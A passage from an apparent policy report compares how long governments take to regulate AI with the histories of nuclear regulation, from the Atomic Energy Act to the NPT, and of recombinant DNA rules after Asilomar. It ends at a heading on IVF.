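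Hung and colleagues give three examples of how long Congress takes to pass an AI proposal, but no median. The flood-forecasting fellowships took 664 days, a law on AI training for federal purchasing staff took 445, and a section of a law against human trafficking took 435. Congress passed the last two in 2022, so neither can be a response to ChatGPT, and neither regulates AI developers. Hung and colleagues compare these delays with the gap of less than 100 days between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a law on purchasing staff does not go out of date with each new model.

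Counts of the topics that federal documents discuss may be more informative. Only nine of the 684 documents mention risks from AI agents interacting with one another, and only one of the nine covers them in any detail. Congress and the agencies have barely begun to recognize these risks, so how long a rule takes to go from proposal to enactment hardly matters yet.

### Six milestones in four jurisdictions

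The T0/T1/T2 framework is the most systematic attempt to compare countries. China was fastest on every milestone for which it had completed a rule. For autonomous vehicles, the framework gives 9.5 months for China and 24 for the US. The US and the UK had too few completed cases to calculate a median. By the end of 2025, no jurisdiction had a binding rule on the biological risks of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures.

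The results include two medians for China, 10.2 and 31 months, and two figures for the EU, about 32 and 62 months. The dates explain most of these differences. China's measures of August 2023 came 8.5 months after ChatGPT and 5 months after GPT-4. Counting the two models as separate cases produces two very short lags from one set of rules, which lowers the median to 10.2 months. The 31-month figure comes from an analysis that merges overlapping milestones. It matches the time from GPT-3 to the deep synthesis rules of January 2023, which is probably its source.

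Both European figures end on 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. That was 32.1 months after ChatGPT and 62.2 months after GPT-3. The longer figure appears in the published results as an upper bound in one place and a lower bound in another. It is simpler to read each figure as the lag for one model.

China and the EU should therefore be timed from the same starting point. Measured from the release of ChatGPT, China took 8.5 months and the EU took 32, almost four times as long. Measured from GPT-3, China took 31 months and the EU took 62, twice as long. Comparing China's 10.2 months with the EU's 62 gives a ratio of six, which has no basis in how the two governments behaved.

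The accompanying account gives at least one wrong date. It places China's draft measures roughly 170 days after ChatGPT's release, but they appeared after 132. It also treats day 258 as the day of enactment, although the final text was published on day 225 and took effect on day 258. Neither error changes China's total lag, but the first makes China look slower to produce a draft and quicker to finish it than it was, because the rules took 126 days to go from draft to application, not 88.

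### Ninety documented failures

Of the 90 documented failures in Failure-First's Governance Lag Index, nine had reached enforcement. Their median lag was 2,032 days, or about 5.6 years, with a range of 65 to 3,008 days.

The shortest case was a driverless taxi's near-miss with a school bus, which led to a recall by the American road-safety regulator. In the longest, journalists documented racial bias in 2016 in an algorithm for predicting whether offenders would reoffend, and the index dates enforcement to 2024. That date is hard to accept because American courts used the algorithm, Congress passed no law on the subject that year, and even in Europe the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply.

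More importantly, the median leaves out the 81 unfinished cases. If regulators take five years to deal with a failure first documented in early 2024, it will not count towards the median until 2029. The median for the full set cannot be observed until about 45 failures have reached enforcement, and the index has nine. Nine in ten of these failures had not yet reached enforcement, some after only a few months and others after years.

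Even the median for completed cases combines different kinds of cases. Four of the nine concern autonomous vehicles, which already had a regulator. Failure-First's later update lists a "completed" lag of 3,362 days that ends with a technical guideline from an American standards agency. The guideline is voluntary, so by the index's own definition the case should still be open. The numbers are too unreliable to show how many years enforcement takes, and are best used to show how rarely it follows a documented failure.

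### Twenty countries without a leading developer

Most research on AI rules covers the US, China and the EU. Schwab and colleagues instead studied middle powers, their term for jurisdictions that have no company at the frontier of AI development but still matter as markets or rule-makers. Five researchers read the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty of them, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, as well as the EU. They recorded every provision on general-purpose AI in four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions, and the reporting of serious incidents. Outside experts checked the results for each country.

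Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The gap was clearest in testing, where six of the 136 provisions were binding and only two of those, one European and one Korean, applied to the model's developer. (The paper's abstract says that only the EU imposes such a duty, which does not match its detailed findings.) Under 90 of the 136 testing provisions, the organisation could test itself.

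The researchers did not calculate lags, but their findings allow a rough estimate. By 30 July 2026, when their search ended, only the EU and South Korea had binding rules requiring developers across the economy to assess the risks of their models. EU law also binds France and Germany, which are in the sample, so four of the twenty jurisdictions had such a rule. Under the Kaplan–Meier method, the share without one falls to 0.85 on day 976, when the EU's duties apply, and to 0.80 on day 1,149, when Korea's apply. Because the share never falls to 0.5, the median can't be estimated, except that it exceeds 1,338 days, or about three years and eight months.

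That estimate is limited because the countries were chosen for variety and three of the four successes come from one law. Counting narrower rules would give more successes, since Australia has a binding online-safety standard that covers some AI services and Brazil has binding rules on AI in its courts and election campaigns. The estimate is still a useful check on accounts of AI governance that cover only the EU, China and summits.

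Some countries that still lack binding AI rules may not have them for a long time. Chile's bill has been before its legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts told the researchers that they did not expect it to go further in its present form. Brazil's bill dates from 2023. South Africa had nothing on general-purpose AI after its government withdrew a draft policy in April 2026.

### Did existing law make some countries faster?

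A popular explanation for these differences is that governments moved quickly where they could use existing powers. Italy is the standard example. The American recall after 65 days also fits, because the regulator already had authority over vehicle defects. China based its measures on existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and Biden based his reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act.

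Italy is a less convincing example than it looks, because existing laws made a fast response possible in other places too, and only the Italian authority took the opportunity. Every data protection authority in the EU had the power under the GDPR that the Garante used, but none of the others blocked ChatGPT. They set up a joint task force two weeks after the Italian order. American agencies also had usable laws on unfair business practices, credit decisions and employment discrimination, but none of them issued a comparable order in 2023.

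Failure-First has a better explanation for its own fastest case, the recall, which it attributes to an identifiable incident, media attention and a regulator with authority over the product. Italy had all three. Liguori and Foco say the Italian authority opened its investigation after vast media coverage of ChatGPT and a recent data breach. The breach occurred on 20 March 2023, so the order came 120 days after ChatGPT's release but only ten days after the first clear harm.

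Public attention might be the more important factor. Regulatory events on AI rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to one a month afterwards, according to a count covering 2015 to 2025 by the researcher behind the T0/T1/T2 framework. Public interest changed suddenly after ChatGPT's release, while existing law did not. However, the statistical tests could not establish whether attention caused the increase, and the count includes many non-binding events.

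It is also hard to separate the effect of existing legal powers from the effect of the type of institution that uses them. The three responses in the first table that had legal force and came within a year were made by a regulator, a group of Chinese government agencies and a president. Utah's legislature, the fastest of those discussed here, took 469 days to pass its law. But officials can usually act alone only because an earlier statute lets them, so "they reused existing law" and "they did not need a legislature" are nearly the same explanation. We cannot tell from a handful of cases which matters more. A fair test would compare countries where officials had these powers with countries where they lacked them, at similar levels of public alarm.

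The explanation also leaves out the time it took to make the older law. The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, and it applied from May 2018, more than six years later. Italy could respond in 120 days because legislators had already written the law for other reasons. The speed of a country's response to AI therefore partly reflects how much suitable law it already had in 2022.

The original purpose of these older laws limits what officials can do with them. Four in five of the public bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and the duties they enforce mostly fall on the organisations they already supervised. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells financial firms to have outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. This rule came quickly because it is a normal requirement for any supplier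 to a bank. It applies to the bank that buys the model, and the company that trained the model has no duty to the regulator. Italy's order did apply to the developer, but it covered only personal data and children's access. For rules on the safety of the models themselves, the relevant lags are still those of the new statutes.

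## Nuclear technology: a law within thirteen months, a treaty after two decades

Congress has yet to pass a general law on the safety of AI models, but President Harry Truman signed one on nuclear energy, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946, 381 days after the first atomic explosion. Agreement between countries took much longer. The United States proposed an international authority for atomic energy in June 1946, but governments did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, until 22 years later.

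### From fission to the Atomic Energy Act

In December 1938, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Physicists soon realised that this process, called fission, also releases neutrons, which could split more nuclei and start a chain reaction (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2010). A controlled chain reaction could generate power, and an uncontrolled one could cause a huge explosion. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942. The US Army exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, in the Trinity test, and three weeks later an American aircraft dropped another on Hiroshima.

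| Start event | Date | Time until Truman signed the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | 7.6 years |
| First reactor | 2 December 1942 | 3.7 years |
| Trinity test | 16 July 1945 | 381 days |
| Bombing of Hiroshima | 6 August 1945 | 360 days |

The two shorter lags better measure how fast Congress worked, because very few people in Washington knew before August 1945 that there was anything to regulate. Even the officials who knew of the bomb gave little thought to controlling it after the war, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*.

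The longer lags are still useful, because the government recognised the technology early. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about "extremely powerful bombs", and in October 1939 Roosevelt replied that he had set up a committee to study uranium. If that letter counts as recognition, the recognition lag was ten months and the response lag was 6.8 years, most of which the government spent building the weapon.

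Once the bomb was public, Congress moved quickly. The first bill, which the Army supported, reached Congress on 3 October 1945. Many of the project's scientists objected that it would keep research under military control and threaten them with ten years in prison for security violations, and Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill on 20 December, and it became law 224 days later. By comparison, the EU took more than three years to adopt its AI Act after it was proposed.

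### Why Congress was so quick

The government already owned the technology. The Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and no private nuclear industry existed to lobby against a public monopoly. Congress mainly debated whether soldiers or civilians should run the programme in peacetime, which is an easier question than how to control products that private companies are already selling.

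Congress also had no older statute it could use instead, as Kreps points out. And legislators had just seen the harm the technology could do, whereas with AI they mostly have to rely on forecasts. By Gosling's figures, the Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 people immediately and a total of 140,000 by the end of 1945.

One case is not enough to separate these explanations, but government ownership was probably the most important. Congress took two decades to create an independent safety regulator after it let private companies into the industry, even though people still remembered Hiroshima.

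### What the Act did and did not do

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian board of five members. The AEC took ownership of all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Nobody else could possess such material without its permission. Congress was in the position Collingridge later described, and admitted in the Act's first section that it could not yet determine the effects of civilian atomic energy and that any legislation would "necessarily be subject to revision from time to time".

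The 1946 Act barred private companies from using atomic energy commercially, creating what the NRC, today's nuclear regulator, calls a "virtual Government monopoly". Congress ended that ban eight years later, when it revised the law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the revision left the section on making and holding weapons largely unchanged. That section lets the president decide whether the armed forces may have nuclear weapons, but nothing in the Act specifies who may order their use.

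The Act's secrecy rules mostly failed. Congress wanted to keep nuclear information from other countries, above all the Soviet Union. But Soviet spies had already penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the biggest secret, that a bomb could work. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, three years after Truman signed the Act.

Safety received little attention. The AEC had to refuse material to any applicant who could not meet its safety standards, but nobody outside the AEC regulated its own plants. The 1954 Act then gave it the conflicting jobs of promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry. Critics in the 1960s thought its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. By 1974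 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should do the two jobs, and Congress abolished the AEC.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent regulator, began work on 19 January 1975. That was 36 years after the discovery of fission, 32 years after the first reactor and 29.5 years after Trinity. Binding safety rules came much sooner, as the AEC had issued some in the 1950s. Even with an independent regulator in place, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. It was only after this accident that the NRC paid much more attention to operator training and to small equipment failures that can turn into severe accidents.

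### The plans of 1946

Diplomats started as quickly as Congress did. On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a commission on atomic energy, according to the US government chronology *Disarmament Negotiations*. On 17 March a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the State Department, sent the Secretary of State a plan for the commission to consider. A panel chaired by David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its leading expert, had done most of the work on the plan.

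The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and its plants for producing fissionable material. The authority would supply national power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that such denaturing is not technically possible, although experts at the time believed it was. The plan therefore rested partly on a scientific mistake, which is a risk of making rules early.

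Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a revised version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, 333 days after Trinity. He left more of the mining to private companies and added penalties for violations. He also insisted that no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss how to enforce the ban.

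At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so its abstention was enough to defeat it.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The two sides disagreed first about the order of the steps, and neither could accept where the other wanted to start. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of nuclear resources, from which the Americans would have learned what the Soviets had. The United States would have given up its bombs only in later stages, so it could have stopped after the survey without giving up much. Gromyko's order would have disarmed the only nuclear power before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building a bomb.

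Inspections made the problem worse. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed Soviet facilities to attack. The Soviet Union had the most to fear because it had no bomb to deter such an attack.

Much of the public argument was about the veto, which probably mattered less. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that war would have been the only real penalty for a great power that broke the agreement, whatever the voting rules.

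Neither government wanted an agreement enough to take these risks. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Americans were sending their troops home from Europe and relied on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, although two of the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted in September 1944, almost correctly, that the lead would last no more than three or four years.

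Documents from Stalin's archive show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal from his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The system would operate within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that this does not show the two men thought an agreement was possible or even desirable, since they also wanted to present a reasonable alternative to the American plan. Forty years later Gromyko was "certain" that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

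Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail. Better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved it. If they are right, the speed of the American proposal made little difference to the result.

### What had changed by the 1960s

| Agreement | First proposed | Signed | In force | Years from Trinity to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | Never | Never | None |
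| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 12.0 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 18.2 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 24.6 |

The treaties that succeeded required much less than Baruch had proposed. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology and discourage military use. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that he also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and draw attention away from the bomb. The IAEA could inspect the facilities and materials that countries placed under its supervision, but it did not own the world's uranium.

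The test ban was also narrow. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing in April 1954, after fallout from an American test injured Japanese fishermen. Talks dragged on for years because the two superpowers could not agree on inspections. They signed the treaty less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them close to war.

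Ireland first suggested the NPT at the UN in 1958. By the time countries signed it, the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, so the question of who should disarm first no longer blocked an agreement. Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate on disarmament. Other members promised not to acquire any and received a right to civilian nuclear technology. According to a RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues, discussed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Britain had tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, so both superpowers could see the danger of further spread.

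The NPT also shifted inspection to civilian plants in countries without nuclear weapons, so the superpowers did not have to open their own weapons programmes to anyone. This made the treaty easier to sign, but many of the other members considered it less fair. The treaty entered into force in 1970, but France and China, both of which had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992, more than 46 years after the Trinity test.

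### Fewer nuclear states, but far more warheads

In 1960 presidential candidate John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* quotes the warning in an extract from a 2019 book by Rosenthal and Stern, and compares it with the 2023 total of nine nuclear-armed states. Only three of the nine acquired their weapons after the NPT took effect. South Africa also built a few bombs after that but dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

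Kennedy's forecast is of limited use for judging the NPT. Five states had nuclear weapons by the end of 1964, so it had already proved too pessimistic four years before anyone signed the treaty.

Warhead numbers, however, rose for decades. The American and Soviet arsenals together grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world total was about 38,000 when the NPT took effect and about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to roughly 12,000. Several treaties between Washington and Moscow contributed to the decline, but so did the end of the Cold War, after which both governments also made large cuts without a treaty.

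| Later treaty | Signed | In force | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | 1972 | The US withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | 1988 | The US withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations |
| START I | 1991 | 1994 | Expired in 2009 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | Never | Several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified |
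| New START | 2010 | 2011 | Expired in February 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017 | 2021 | No nuclear-armed state has joined |

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor ready, which left the two largest arsenals without a legally binding limit.

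The IAEA's record is mixed as well. Its inspectors make about 3,000 checks a year at nuclear sites, far more scrutiny than any international body gives AI. But they can miss what a government hides. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the agency sought wider powers after the programme was discovered in 1991. Libya pursued a weapons programme in breach of its obligations until giving it up in 2004. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report violations to the Security Council but cannot punish them.

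### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

Supporters of the NPT can point to how it works as well as to the small number of nuclear states. Inspections make it harder to secretly divert civilian material to a bomb. Members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. A government that has promised not to build a bomb also has more to lose if others catch it trying. In a 2016 statistical study, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after allowing for the fact that countries with little interest in such weapons were more likely to join.

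That last problem is the sceptics' main argument. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left. These were the countries that most wanted a bomb, so their absence is what one would expect if governments sign treaties that forbid only what they did not plan to do.

Rosenthal and Stern say that security alliances, sanctions and export controls, among other tools, may also have prevented the spread of weapons, and that the explanation may differ from country to country. Japan and most members of NATO could rely on American protection. Force played a part too. The Security Council had Iraq's programme dismantled after the Gulf War, and Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007.

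The treaty probably reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, mainly by making secret programmes riskier and by giving other countries agreed grounds to object. The size of its effect is much less certain, because alliances and threats also discouraged many of the same countries from seeking weapons.

### How far nuclear history applies to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The review argues that a comparison can help even where the technologies differ. It can supply concepts such as deterrence and warnings about approaches that failed, and it can make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. However, the review included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI,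 so its sample overrepresents people who find the comparison useful.

Even these researchers doubt the most popular proposal, an IAEA for AI. Software is much harder to monitor than uranium, and private companies do most AI development. Some would have inspectors track advanced chips instead, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and anyone with a copy of a trained model can use it without repeating the training. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) therefore suggests a nuclear-style structure only for AI that poses serious risks, requires substantial resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor.

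In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the government needs time and space to address the threats from AI, which a race would hardly provide. She does accept that both cases show the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. Unlike a nuclear weapon, however, a released model does its harm indirectly, when other people later misuse it.

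Her objection is strongest against using the Manhattan Project as a model for building AI. It is weaker against using nuclear history to study how long rules take, if the comparison uses the right part of that history. The 381 days to the Atomic Energy Act measure how fast a government organised a technology it already owned. Private companies own most advanced AI, as they came to own nuclear power stations after 1954. The closer precedent for AI safety rules is therefore the 20 years between the opening of that industry and the start of the NRC, although the AEC issued safety rules for much of that time.

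## Biotechnology: early research rules and later law

The first American law on nuclear energy covered a technology that the government already owned. Genetic engineering began in university laboratories, and the researchers themselves asked for safety rules. Researchers got these rules within three years, but national rules that also covered companies took five years in Britain and thirteen in the United States. Human embryo research, cloning and genome editing each followed a different course, and in one case the law came decades before the technology.

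### From a postponed experiment to Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group also considered putting the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Donald Fredrickson, who later directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) how another biologist telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object. By the autumn Berg had postponed the *E. coli* step.

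Berg's method was laborious, but an easier one soon followed. In 1972 researchers found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, which attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to combine two pieces of bacterial DNA that carried resistance to different antibiotics. When Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, someone exclaimed, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.

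On 18 July 1974 the Academy's committee, chaired by Berg, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: those that might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and those that used DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force, but every laboratory appears to have complied.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most experiments under precautions matched to the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as secure laboratories, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that should die if they escaped. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to the scientists in court if their work hurt someone, and Berg later said that the lawyers' session changed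 the outcome. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. The next day an NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

### Three years or thirteen

The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they took effect the same day (NIH, 1976). The table's count starts in June 1973, when Boyer described the easier method.

| Rule | Date | Years from June 1973 | Who had to obey |
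|---|---|---|---|
| Interim NIH rules | February 1975 | 1.7 | Federally funded US laboratories |
| NIH guidelines | June 1976 | 3.0 | NIH laboratories and those it funded |
| Ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts | February 1977 | 3.7 | All laboratories in the city |
| British genetic manipulation regulations | August 1978 | 5.1 | All laboratories in Britain, including companies |
| US Coordinated Framework | June 1986 | 13.0 | Companies whose products fell under existing laws |
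| Two European directives adopted | April 1990 | 16.9 | Member states, which had to pass national laws |
| Cartagena Protocol enters into force | September 2003 | 30.2 | Countries that had joined |

A laboratory that broke the NIH guidelines could lose its grants. This was a serious threat because the NIH provided more than 90% of American research money, according to David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers. The NIH carried it out against Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, who lost several grants after treating two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the required approval.

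In *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, Johnson (1982) reports that other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for the research they funded and that most companies complied voluntarily. Berg thought companies had good reason to comply, because neighbours might have picketed a plant that ignored the guidelines and because companies could afford secure buildings more easily than universities could. He and Baltimore recalled that industry complied fully, but as organisers of the Asilomar conference they had an interest in its success.

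The American lag was three years if rules attached to grants count, and thirteen if only national rules for companies count. The Coordinated Framework was a White House policy that divided responsibility among agencies under existing laws. Congress has still not passed a general law on the safety of genetic engineering, so the lag is already 53 years if only such a law counts.

Britain took only five years to cover companies because its regulations relied on a general workplace safety act from 1974. The regulations required anyone planning genetic manipulation to notify the authorities first. The two European directives went further, with one covering contained work and the other covering the release of modified organisms into the environment.

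Under the Cartagena Protocol, which countries adopted in January 2000, an exporter must get the importing country's consent before the first shipment of living modified organisms, such as seeds, meant for release there. The United States, Canada and Argentina, three of the largest growers of genetically modified crops, have not joined, but their exporters must still follow the importing country's law.

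### How the rules loosened

The guidelines needed revision within six months, according to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection. Those experts knew that *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, was unlikely to cause an epidemic. A workshop in June 1977 concluded the same, but the rules were "practically frozen" until the revised guidelines took effect in January 1979.

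The NIH took two and a half years to change its guidelines, although people often praise guidelines for being faster to change than laws. The change was slow because the guidelines had no procedure for revision, and because the NIH also had to hold hearings, assess the environmental impact and defend two lawsuits. The 1979 version added a procedure that let anyone propose a change and required the NIH to publish the proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee debated it in public.

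The NIH then relaxed its rules quickly. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with E. coli K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies. It relaxed the rules again that November, and in July 1981 it exempted most K-12 research. Baltimore and a colleague proposed making the whole code voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep it mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

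Some of the evidence came from experiments in which Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The rest came from experience. The US National Library of Medicine notes in *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* that three decades of research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen. That alone could mean either that the work was safe or that the precautions were effective. But there was still no such pathogen as the precautions were relaxed and the number of experiments grew enormously, which suggests that most of the work was safe.

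Research on patients was riskier. In 1996 the NIH proposed, in *Recombinant DNA Research*, to leave approval of human gene transfer trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had legal authority over them. Three years later an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial in Philadelphia. The NIH then found that researchers running similar trials had not promptly reported hundreds of serious adverse events to it, although its guidelines required them to.

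The rules for crops have different gaps. The US Department of Agriculture regulated modified plants under a law on plant pests. In 2016 it did not review a mushroom edited to resist browning, because the mushroom contained no pest DNA. The EU had stricter rules, and its highest court ruled in 2018 that they covered gene-edited crops. In December 2025, European negotiators agreed to exempt many of these crops from most of the requirements.

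### Is Asilomar a good model?

Admirers of Asilomar see it as proof that scientists can govern themselves, because researchers noticed a danger before anyone was hurt, stopped their own experiments, and wrote rules that officials could loosen later. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) calls the meeting's reputation "near-mythic". Vermeer suggests that the way genetic engineering is governed might suit AI that is widely accessible but potentially very dangerous.

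The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, commissioned a study to check whether the familiar story was true (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). The study, Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), finds that the scientists achieved their immediate aims. The pause held, the conference produced recommendations, and laboratories followed them. Laboratory safety also improved, which was useful because many biologists had entered the field without learning to handle germs.

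However, Grace concludes that the dangers the scientists feared were "close to non-existent", so Asilomar cannot show whether its precautions would have prevented a disaster. At least one precaution, the use of crippled *E. coli*, was weaker than people thought. The geneticist George Church told her that his group had retested these bacteria and found that they could survive on nutrients from broken-up wild bacteria. Grace also doubts that the scientists would have stopped much of their research if it had looked more dangerous. They wanted to continue their work and avoid outside regulation, and several of them noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were the safe ones.

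Matthew Cobb, a zoologist and historian of genetics, points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) that participants at Asilomar did not debate biological weapons, which a 1972 treaty had apparently dealt with. The Soviet Union had nonetheless begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its delegation to the meeting were involved in it. In June 1982, the NIH's advisory committee similarly decided against banning the use of recombinant DNA in weapons because the treaty already covered it.

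Discussing deliberate misuse at Asilomar probably would not have stopped the Soviet programme, because a government that was violating a treaty was unlikely to obey an American funding agency. The omission matters more for the meeting's reputation, because the guidelines addressed accidents and could do little about deliberate misuse.

Cobb's point about money is more damaging. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb argues that if the public had known, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. He also thinks societies should debate a technology before it is commercialized, for much the same reason as Collingridge.

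A House subcommittee published studies of genetic engineering in 1972 and 1974, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing two months after Asilomar. But by Fredrickson's account, the first bills to regulate the research came in February 1977, after the NIH had issued its guidelines. These dates only partly support some critics' claim that Congress was already considering legislation, which would make the scientists' restraint less voluntary than it looked. Even without a bill, the threat of regulation was real. Alexander Capron, a lawyer at the meeting, told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had warned the scientists that less sympathetic people would step in if they did not take the lead.

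Congress considered at least twelve bills in the late 1970s and passed none. Berg later attributed this to the founding of Genentech, an early biotechnology company, and its first sale of shares, because politicians then saw that the technology would be valuable. The share sale cannot explain much, since it took place in October 1980, about two years after the main bills had failed. Fredrickson emphasises lobbying by scientists, and legislators also disagreed about whether a federal law should override local ones. The guidelines probably helped opponents of legislation, who could say that rules already existed.

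In March 1977, Berg told an interviewer that he did not know whether he would do the same again, according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute.

Few fields could copy Asilomar easily. *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, finds only six cases that resemble AI development. Self-governance seems more likely when a field is small, respected scientists support it and the government might otherwise intervene. Genetic engineering met these conditions in 1975 and also depended on one main funder, the NIH. AI companies raise most of their money privately, so no agency has the leverage over them that the NIH had over biologists.

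### IVF: twelve years to a British law

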